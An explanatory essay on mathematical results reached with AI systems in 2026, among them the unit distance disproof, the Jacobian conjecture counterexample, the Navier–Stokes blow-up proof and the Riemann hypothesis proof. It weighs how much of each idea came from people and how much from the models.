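In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős improved on this by using a different distance in the same grid. In a 5 by 5 grid, 40 pairs of points are 1 apart, but 48 pairs are √5 apart, because a move of 1 in one direction and 2 in the other has length √5. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 makes those 48 pairs 1 apart. Larger grids allow better choices of distance. The moves (1, 8) and (4, 7) both have length √65, and with changes of sign and order there are 16 such moves, so a big grid of n points has almost 8n pairs at that distance. At distance √1105 there are almost 16n pairs, which is over 15 million in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid.

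The numbers 5, 65 (5 × 13) and 1105 (5 × 13 × 17) are products of primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Each additional prime of this kind doubles the number of moves but also makes them longer, so the grid has to grow. *A proof of Erdős's lower bound* shows that balancing these two effects gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some positive constant c.

 Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent approaches 1.

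Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. The best proven upper bound, n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

The OpenAI model proved that for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs at unit distance. Its proof gave no value for δ, but OpenAI (2026) credits the mathematician Will Sawin with showing that δ can be 0.014. With that value, the bound exceeds the grid's count only for enormous n. For a million points, n^1.014 is about 1.2 million, far below the 15 million pairs in the grid.

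### From one number system to many

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the model's proof. The proof starts from Erdős's grid, with each point (a, b) written as a complex number a + bi. In this number system, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives, for example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which are two of the moves of length √65. Erdős got more moves by using more primes, while the new construction keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems.

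These systems are number fields, which one gets by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. Adding √2, for example, gives all numbers a + b√2 with a and b fractions. Two fractions describe each number, so the field has degree 2. The construction then has four steps:

1. Take a suitable field of real numbers with degree f, and add i to it. A well-chosen prime, such as 101, now splits into f pairs of conjugate factors, instead of the single pair (10 + i)(10 − i).
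2. Choose one factor from each pair, which can be done in 2^f ways. The factors are ideals, which multiply like numbers but need not be numbers. Ideals fall into classes, and the ratio of two products in the same class is an actual number α. Dividing α by its complex conjugate gives a number of absolute value 1, so adding it to a point moves that point by a distance of 1.
3. Each number in the field has f versions, just as √2 has the versions √2 and −√2. With these versions as coordinates, the numbers with a fixed denominator form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions. The moves from step 2 have length 1 in every coordinate. Keep the points of the lattice, or of a shifted copy, whose coordinates all have absolute value at most R.
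4. Discard all coordinates except one. Different points stay different, because no version of a nonzero number is zero, and the moves still have length 1. The result is a finite set of points in the plane.

The number of points n is at most B^f, and a point has on average at least g^f others at distance 1, where B and g are fixed and g > 1. Since g^f = (B^f)^δ for some fixed δ > 0, this average is at least n^δ, however large f is.

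The hard part is keeping g above 1. The number of ideal classes grows with f, and so does the share of moves that lead outside the chosen region. Both effects stay manageable if the root discriminant, which measures how widely spaced the lattice is per dimension, stays bounded while the degree grows. Such fields exist by a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, which implies that a symmetry group of the relevant kind is infinite if it has d generators and at most d²/4 relations. In a simple example from the companion paper, d is 5 and there are at most 6 relations, so there are infinitely many such fields. This example gives a δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

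### Why specialists had not joined the parts

Most of the ingredients were already in the literature, as Alon and colleagues document:

| Ingredient | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Numbers of absolute value 1 in a field of this kind | Counting them in one fixed field |
| Comparing ideals in the same class | Ellenberg and Venkatesh's work on class groups |
| Infinite towers of fields with bounded root discriminant | Lenstra's codes; Litsyn and Tsfasman's sphere packings |
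| Primes that split at every level of a tower | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work in number theory |

The new step was to let the degree grow without limit in a problem about the plane. Codes and sphere packings are already high-dimensional, so people studying them had a reason to try high-dimensional lattices, but people studying the plane had no such reason.

Sawin identifies a further obstacle. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to replace his number field with another fixed one and use more primes. This gives Erdős's bound again for any choice of field, so the calculation gives no sign that changing the field could help. The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He also thought of increasing the degree, but found it intimidating because there were so many ways to set up the construction and it was hard to keep any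 intuition about them.

Most people had not looked for a counterexample. Erdős believed his conjecture, and mathematicians had proved similar bounds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Thomas Bloom says a human discoverer would have needed time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove it, faith that other number fields would help, and enough class field theory to see that suitable towers exist. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had gathered a month earlier to look for one. However, she made that judgement after reading the solution, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

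On the six-level scale, the decisive step is a recombination of towers from algebraic number theory with Erdős's construction in discrete geometry. The lemma that turns a high-dimensional lattice into a planar set is arguably a new device, but it is short, and the proof doesn't change how mathematicians state problems about distances. The idea does pass an early version of Thurston's test. The later work that OpenAI lists includes a paper by Bloom, Sawin and two others showing that the sum-product conjecture, another well-known conjecture of this kind, is false for real numbers.

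### What the model was given

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* includes the prompt, which another AI system had written. The prompt contained the problem and an instruction to prove or disprove Erdős's bound, with partial progress ruled out. It had no mention of number fields and no hint about whether the bound was true. An automated grading system marked the solution correct before any person examined it closely. People then checked, reorganised and simplified the argument.

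Arul Shankar, another author of the companion paper, reports that the model spent most of its reasoning trying to build a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it reached the decisive one. So the model found the direction of the search without the prompt specifying it.

OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose and says it was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. In the announcement, OpenAI does not name the model or say how many problems the collection contains. It released only an abridged version of the model's reasoning.

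There is some evidence that other systems could have found the idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure. This is the developers' own claim, and they chose the problem after OpenAI's success.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. Its partial derivatives form a square table whose determinant is called the Jacobian determinant. Wherever this determinant is nonzero, the map is locally invertible, meaning points close to each other have different images.

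The map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y) is a simple example. The rows of its table of partial derivatives are (1, 2y) and (0, 1), so the determinant is 1 everywhere. Its inverse, which takes (x, y) to (x − y², y), is also a polynomial map. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. The one-variable case is easy to prove, because the graph of a polynomial with a constant derivative is a straight line.

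Alpöge's counterexample is a map in three variables. With u = 1 + xy, its coordinates are:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Two finite calculations are enough to check the counterexample. The first is to multiply out the Jacobian determinant, where everything cancels except −2. The second is to evaluate the map at (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). All three points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. At the second point, for instance, u is −1/2, and the coordinates of the image are −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

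Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean. According to Porto's *Beyond Correctness* (2026), people formalized the result in both systems within hours, against a version of the conjecture fixed in advance. This largely removes the worry that the formal statement doesn't match the conjecture.

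### Where the map comes from

The formula looks like a remarkable coincidence. The determinant could have had more than a thousand coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them are zero, even though each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted two days after the announcement, explains most of this coincidence by multiplying simple polynomials.

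Multiplying a linear polynomial L = as + bt by a quadratic Q = cs² + dst + et² gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors. Any of the three can be L, with the other two multiplied to give Q, so three different pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic, and multiplication is not invertible.

The map can still be locally invertible. If L and Q have no root in common, a small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to L. The only remaining ambiguity is that L and Q can be rescaled without changing their product, for example by doubling L and halving Q. Tao removes this ambiguity by requiring a²e − abd + b²c = 1. This expression is the resultant of L and Q, which is zero exactly when they share a root, so the condition also ensures that they don't.

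The pairs have five coefficients and the cubics have four. The resultant condition reduces the space of pairs to four dimensions. Fixing the coefficient of s²t in the cubic at 1, which means ad + bc = 1, then reduces both spaces to three dimensions. The remaining step is to show that the pairs satisfying both conditions form ordinary three-dimensional space, up to a polynomial change of coordinates.

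If a is not zero, b and c are free and the two equations determine d and e. If a is zero, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b = c = 1 and d and e are free. Either way, the solutions for a given a form a plane. Setting a = x, b = 1 + xy and c = 1 − 3xy/2 − x²z/2 makes d and e polynomials in x, y and z too, so the planes fit together smoothly. The coordinates of Alpöge's map are be, 2(ae + bd) and 2ac, which are the three free coefficients of the cubic with the last two doubled.

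Local invertibility also explains why the determinant is constant, because a locally invertible map has a determinant that is never zero, and a polynomial over the complex numbers that is never zero must be constant. The three points with the same image come from the cubic s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2), with a different factor taken as L for each point.

Tao had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why the solutions form ordinary space. In August, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) gave one that does not depend on coordinates.

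### Who found the map

Alpöge posted the map on 19 July 2026. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he used Claude Fable 5 and thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for suggesting the problem. These credits do not show what Alpöge asked the model, how many attempts failed, or whether he steered it towards a type of map. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, notes that Alpöge did not respond to a request for comment. The evidence about the model's autonomy is much weaker than for the unit distance proof, where the prompt and the model's answer are public.

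A person could perhaps have found the map by elementary means. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts with the polynomial x + x²y, extends it to x + x²y + x³z, and looks for two more polynomials to complete the map. Rescaling the coordinates of the result gives Alpöge's map. But the paper appeared two months after the announcement, when mathematicians already knew that a counterexample existed in three dimensions.

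The map counts as a new device because it is an explicit construction without known precedent. Its ingredients are classical, but one particular slice of a familiar multiplication map is, surprisingly, ordinary space. This rating covers only the map, not how it was found. Without a record of the search, outsiders cannot tell whether Claude found it through the structure that Tao described or by adjusting formulas until one worked.

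Other mathematicians soon built on Alpöge's counterexample. Extending the map by leaving extra coordinates unchanged gives counterexamples in every higher dimension, and *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) recovers the map as the first case of a general scheme. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) uses the counterexample to refute a conjecture about differential operators that was known to be equivalent to the Jacobian conjecture. The two-dimensional case remains open.

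### Refutation and proof as evidence

Timothy Gowers at first thought that the model had proved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that it had refuted it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. When Larry Guth and Nets Katz largely solved Erdős's related problem about distinct distances, they brought in tools that mathematicians later used to solve many other problems. Bloom likewise observes that the refutation provides no powerful new geometric tools, and that a proof would probably have needed them.

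Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For unit distances, one hint would be to look for a counterexample. Another, which Sawin proposed, would be to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short and that Guth and Katz's proof would need a longer one, though he calls this wild speculation. He also points out that even a short hint can be valuable, since he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture.

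The two refutations also differ in logical form. The Jacobian map is a single object that a computer can check in seconds. No single set of points could refute the unit distance conjecture, because Erdős's bound concerns what happens as the number of points grows without limit. The model had to prove a theorem about infinitely many sets, and a program that scores one arrangement at a time, as AlphaEvolve does, could not have done so. Tao's count of coefficients suggests that a blind search would have had almost no chance of finding the Jacobian map either. In both cases something had to direct the search towards a small and unusual family of objects.

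OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 included proofs as well as refutations. An internal version of Astra disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture about certain groups and proved Ehrhart's conjecture about the volume of convex bodies in every dimension. The sphere-packing result is also a proof. It limits how much of space any arrangement of equal balls can fill. *New upper bounds on sphere packings I* (Cohn and Elkies, 2001) had adapted a method from error-correcting codes, in which a suitable auxiliary function gives an upper limit on the density. OpenAI says its new bounds reach the threshold of this method. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, calls the result the first improvement since 1978 to a major limit in high dimensions. Going by these descriptions, the advance extends an existing method and does not introduce a new framework. *New upper bounds for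 average kissing numbers* (2026) already cites the companion manuscript on codes.

Refutations also leave open what is true instead. The largest possible number of unit distances is now known to lie between n^1.014 and n^(4/3), and Senger (2026) published an unfinished attempt to lower the upper bound, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. Proofs usually settle more, but they do not always need deeper ideas. Astra's September proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture about trees covered every graph in a few lines. The length of Gowers's list of hints may therefore be a better guide to how much insight a result required than whether it was a proof or a refutation.

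## Whose ideas are in the Navier–Stokes and Riemann hypothesis proofs?

Gowers's idea of counting hints is also useful for the two most famous results of autumn 2026, because people gave the machines hints while they worked on both. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each since 2000. Computers have checked both proofs, but the accounts of who thought of what come mainly from people with a stake in the answer.

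### The forced Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with velocity u, pressure p, viscosity ν and outside force f, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, and ∇·u = 0

The term (u·∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate energy in ever smaller and faster swirls. The term νΔu describes friction, which smooths the motion. The problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its velocity grows without limit in a finite time. Jean Leray made the first major progress in 1934. As Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains, he showed that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time, and that solutions in a weaker sense, which need not be smooth, last forever.

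Charles Fefferman wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, which accepts a proof of any of four statements. A and B are that a flow without an outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space (A) or in a periodic box (B). C and D are that smoothness can fail in those same two settings when an outside force is allowed. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) summarises C as the claim that there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution of bounded energy lasts forever. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D.

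The official problem allows a force but requires it to stay smooth. One can pick any flow that blows up, put it into the equations and call whatever is left over the force. The equations then hold automatically, as OpenAI's manuscript *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* points out, but the force usually becomes infinite too. The difficulty is to find a flow for which the separate terms in the equations grow without limit yet cancel so precisely that the force remains smooth at the moment of blow-up.

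### The human blow-up programme

Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid says that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations could blow up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* dates the change in opinion to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found evidence of blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Their fluid filled a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spun in opposite directions. Most later work used computers in a similar way, but Córdoba's doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a technique in his 2021 dissertation that needed no computer.

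Laín-Sanclemente (2026), in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*, explains this technique for a simpler two-dimensional fluid. He has worked on it with both men.

1. Write the flow as a sum of infinitely many layers, each much smaller and more rapidly varying than the one before.
2. Require the first n layers together to solve the equations, for every n. Subtracting the equations for n − 1 layers from those for n layers leaves an equation for layer n alone, in which the earlier layers are already known.
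3. Choose a shape for the layer, such as a wave confined to a small region, that has almost no effect on itself. This removes the nonlinear term that makes fluid equations so hard. The force absorbs the small error.
4. Since layer n occupies a tiny region, the earlier flow looks very simple there. A few ordinary differential equations then describe the layer's position, shape and strength.
5. Use the force to introduce layer n, and let layer n − 1 amplify it. Then introduce layer n + 1, and continue. The steps get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

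The obstacle was the smoothness of the force. In an illustrative example from Laín-Sanclemente, one of the errors that the force must absorb is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the third layer and 10⁻¹⁵ for the fourth. But each layer varies so rapidly that the first derivative of this error is about 1,600 for the third layer and 500 million for the fourth. The force is therefore continuous but not smooth.

By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a rough force of this kind. In 2025 Córdoba, Laín-Sanclemente and a third colleague did the same for the Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid of varying density. Their force had one derivative, and that derivative was only slightly better than continuous.

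Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, then used AI models to obtain smooth forces for the Boussinesq and Euler equations. Quanta Magazine reports that they had a Lean-checked proof for Euler by 22 August 2026. They state in *Blowup for the Boussinesq equations with smooth forcing* that they follow Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme. Their paper with Matei Coiculescu on fluid in a porous medium names the two Spanish mathematicians in its title, *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026).

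Viscosity makes the problem harder because it damps a wave at a rate proportional to the square of its frequency, so it most strongly suppresses the finest layers, which the cascade depends on. Even so, hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) posted *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, which described blow-up of the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force as widely expected. That night, the post *Finite-time blowup* on the mathematics blog Quomodocumque relayed his view that the method did not seem far from achieving it.

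### The 88-hour run

Most of what is known about the run comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems and decided to try the model on all the open ones.

The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their groups. Staff gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so that the system looked for both a proof and a refutation. The staff also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force.

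Because of that result, the staff decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and switched them to a newer version of the model when it became available. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and had received ideas from other groups. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version.

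The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that company representatives said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared the staff to a bumble bee carrying pollen between groups. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results. If so, the ideas in the prompts came from machines, but deciding which ideas to spread and where to move thousands of agents took judgement. It isn't clear how much of that judgement came from Codex and how much from the staff.

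### Was the proof part of the human programme?

The manuscript describes a vortex that spirals inward while fluid flows out along its axis. The vortex narrows faster than it shortens, and it speeds up as it contracts, which strengthens the shear in the surrounding fluid.

Laín-Sanclemente counts OpenAI's Euler and Navier–Stokes proofs among the layer cascades. Yet the manuscript calls the main shape of its vortex "self-similar", meaning it keeps roughly the same form as it shrinks, and his notes present self-similar solutions as the main alternative to cascades. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a self-similar core could amplify layers around it. OpenAI's Euler manuscript, *Finite time blowup for the Euler equation*, also cites earlier work. Craik and Criminale had constructed waves whose effects on themselves cancel out, and Fabijonas and Holm had proposed stacking them. Le Dizès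 and Leblanc then showed that such a stack generally satisfies the equations only along a single path through the fluid, so it cannot serve as the background for the next wave.

Fefferman considers Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), Benjamin Antieau, a mathematician at Northwestern University, similarly says the AI followed a programme other mathematicians developed over many years. The cascade can reasonably be called a framework on the six-level scale, because it replaces a fluid equation with a list of much simpler ones and works for many different fluids. Other mathematicians are also reusing it. Laín-Sanclemente lists October papers by Mimi Dai and Fan Zheng that use it to obtain blow-up in a porous medium without an outside force.

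OpenAI's agents appear to have made the step from there to Navier–Stokes, which required handling viscosity while keeping the force smooth. That step may well involve a new technique, but on the available evidence, people contributed the most clearly original idea in the proof's history.

### The dispute over unpublished work

Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their results about 12 hours before OpenAI did. Buckmaster said OpenAI turned to the problem only after hearing about his work, and pressed him to accept publication arrangements he refused. He also said he was twice asked to remove Alpöge from a paper because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

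The origin of the ideas depends on whether their unpublished drafts helped OpenAI's model. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI anuncia la resolución del problema de Navier-Stokes mediante IA* (2026), Buckmaster said that drafts of the research had passed through Codex. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used this data and was not making an accusation. Some press reports nevertheless called it a plagiarism dispute.

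*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

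Both sides agree about the rumour. By OpenAI's account it contained no method, but it was still useful to the company, because a rumour that someone has solved a famous problem suggests that current methods are good enough to make an attempt worth spending millions of dollars on. The agents also had a stored copy of the internet, so they could have read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers.

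The Euler results are some evidence for OpenAI's denial. Its agents proved blow-up without an outside force, whereas Alpöge and Buckmaster's September proof needed one, so copying their drafts would not have been enough. But the dates do not rule out copying, because the pair had their Euler proof by 22 August, six days before OpenAI says it began training the model. Only an independent inspection of the training data and the agents' messages could settle the matter.

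| Part of the work | Who supplied it | On whose word |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | OpenAI's staff, after the rumour | OpenAI; Buckmaster agrees that the rumour came first |
| Choice of route | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed blow-up with a force; OpenAI's staff assigned C and D to some groups | Published papers, Fefferman and Laín-Sanclemente for the programme; OpenAI for the assignment |
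| Key step: a flow that blows up while its force stays smooth | The agents, using ideas passed between groups | OpenAI alone |
| Execution | The agents, with GPT-6 Astra for the Lean version | OpenAI; the Lean check supports the proof's correctness but doesn't show who did the work |

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result than OpenAI's, a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. The unforced case is harder because there is no force to absorb errors. Tao notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge and Buckmaster again relied heavily on AI.

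### From counting points to counting primes

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. It is equivalent to a statement about how evenly the primes are spread, and it implies that the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes below x never grows much faster than √x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below 10¹², and the estimate is off by about 38,000, while √x is a million.

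Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Polynomials whose coefficients are whole numbers modulo a prime p behave much like whole numbers, and they factor uniquely into "primes". Curves such as y² = f(x) have zeta functions in this setting, and the corresponding hypothesis limits how many solutions a curve can have. For instance, the equation y² = x³ + 1 modulo 7 has 11 solutions. The expected number is about 7, and the hypothesis allows a difference of at most 2√7, about 5.3.

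André Weil proved this version in the 1940s using advanced geometry. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary method for curves like these, which works roughly as follows:

- If f(x) is a nonzero square modulo p, then x gives two solutions. If f(x) is zero it gives one, and otherwise none. So the task is to show that the number S of values x for which f(x) is a nonzero square is close to p/2.
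- Find a polynomial R, not identically zero, that vanishes m times at each of these S values. This means that R and its first m − 1 derivatives are all zero there. Each of these requirements is an equation for the coefficients of R, and a suitable R exists if there are more coefficients than equations.
- A polynomial cannot have more roots than its degree, even when repeated roots count repeatedly. So mS is at most the degree of R.
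- Stepanov kept the degree down to about mp/2 plus a constant times p. Dividing by m, and choosing m to be about √p, shows that S is at most p/2 plus a constant times √p. A similar argument for non-squares gives the lower bound.

The method depends on derivatives, but whole numbers have no useful derivatives. Suppose D assigned a derivative to each whole number and obeyed the usual rules. Since 1 = 1 × 1, the product rule gives D(1) = 2D(1), so D(1) = 0. Every positive whole number is a sum of 1s, so its derivative would be zero too. Derivatives therefore cannot detect repeated vanishing in whole numbers as they do in polynomials.

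Mathematicians would learn about the connection between the two settings, as well as about primes, from a proof that got around this obstacle. Hector Pasten, a mathematician cited in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, said that a correct proof that people understood would complete a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

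### Alpöge's account

Alpöge described the discovery in a four-page note. According to Hindustan Times, he started from Stepanov's proof and found a chain of transformations to use in place of the derivative. He says Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be.

IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) identifies the transformations as theta lifts and gives the length Claude suggested as √X, where X is a quantity in the argument. A theta lift turns an automorphic form, which is a highly symmetric function, into another one with a different group of symmetries. Mathematicians have used theta lifts for decades, but using a long chain of them in place of a derivative may be new.

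According to the note's timeline, as reported in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), work began in earnest on 6 October. Alpöge tried several approaches, including one on 20 October that concerned the distribution of primes. The breakthrough came on 15 November from combining several methods, and the proof of the generalised hypothesis followed a day later. HeadTopics adds that Claude proposed important ideas about how to combine existing methods. On that account, Claude contributed more than a number and may have devised part of the route to the proof.

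It is hard to judge how much insight it took to choose the length of the chain. In Stepanov's proof, m has to be about √p for the argument to reach the right bound, and someone who knew that might try a square root for the chain's length as a matter of routine. But it might have been difficult to see that a chain that long would work, since most of the proof could consist of showing that it does. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that it "far outpaced me" near the end.

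Alpöge also warns in a footnote that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. His account of them draws on a machine-written summary and, he says, "might make zero sense". So the division of credit may be wrong even if he is honest about what he remembers.

| Part of the work | Who supplied it | On whose word |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Alpöge | His note |
| Choice of route: Stepanov's method, with a chain of theta lifts | Alpöge, perhaps with ideas from Claude about combining methods | His note, as Hindustan Times and HeadTopics report it |
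| Key step: a chain of length √X | Claude | His note, with the warning that his summary may be wrong |
| Execution | Mostly Claude | His note; the Lean checks support the proof's correctness but don't show who did the work |

All these press reports rely on the same note, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Alpöge's account is more believable because he gives up personal credit by praising Claude. But he works for Anthropic, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* points out that he announced the proof a day after the company's stock market debut. He called the timing "horrible" and rejected a cynical reading of it. His claims about Claude, like OpenAI's claims about its agents, need a record of the prompts and answers to support them. The announcement did not specify which version of Claude he used.

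An earlier paper on the zeros of the zeta function, Claude (2026), dated 10 August, divides the credit more explicitly. It lists the model as the author and credits it with the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and Ralph Furman and Alpöge studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it.

### Checks, the prize and a rival proof

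Alpöge published the Riemann proof only as Lean code because a written version would have been unreadable. The machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the code has about 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, which the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed.

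The checks addressed the risks that the code proved the wrong statement and that the proof had a gap or a hidden assumption. On the first, unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the theorem matches the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. On the second, Andrew Sutherland compiled every file and found that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof, and Mint reports that two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks. He has also drafted an explanation of the mathematics.

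The verified code includes the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and are used to study primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. It doesn't cover all the wider families of functions for which mathematicians expect a similar statement to hold.

The Clay Institute has not accepted either solution. It still listed Navier–Stokes as unsolved on 9 September and the Riemann hypothesis on 22 November. This casts no doubt on the proofs, because the institute's rules require that at least two years pass after a solution appears in a qualifying publication and that mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

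Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Understanding AI reports that Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier, and that they were still checking it in late November. If the draft is correct, human ideas were enough to solve the problem. Mathematicians could then see whether Alpöge and Claude's proof depends on anything that Masullo's does not.

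## What has AI added to theoretical computer science, optimization and learning theory?

Alignment theory draws more on these three fields than on number theory. Optimization studies the procedures used to train AI systems. Learning theory studies what a program can infer from data, and complexity theory, a part of theoretical computer science, studies what any program can compute with limited time or memory. AI's contributions range from a short argument found over three evenings to a claimed result that, if correct, would remove an assumption behind hundreds of papers.

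### Does Nesterov's method settle down?

To minimise a function, gradient descent repeatedly moves a point a small step in the direction that makes the function fall fastest. For a smooth convex function, whose graph is shaped like a bowl that may have a flat bottom, the gap between the function's value and its minimum after k steps is at most a constant divided by k. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov added momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous one, and improved the bound to a constant divided by k². The value therefore approaches the minimum, but if the bottom is flat, momentum might keep carrying the point back and forth along it forever.

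Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, had tried and failed to rule this out. In October 2025 he tried again with GPT-5 Pro. According to OpenAI, he wanted a problem that others had attempted but that was simple enough to have a short proof.

Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, describe the work. They began with a simplified version in which the point X moves continuously, like a ball rolling with friction that fades over time t:

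X″ + (3/t)X′ + ∇f(X) = 0

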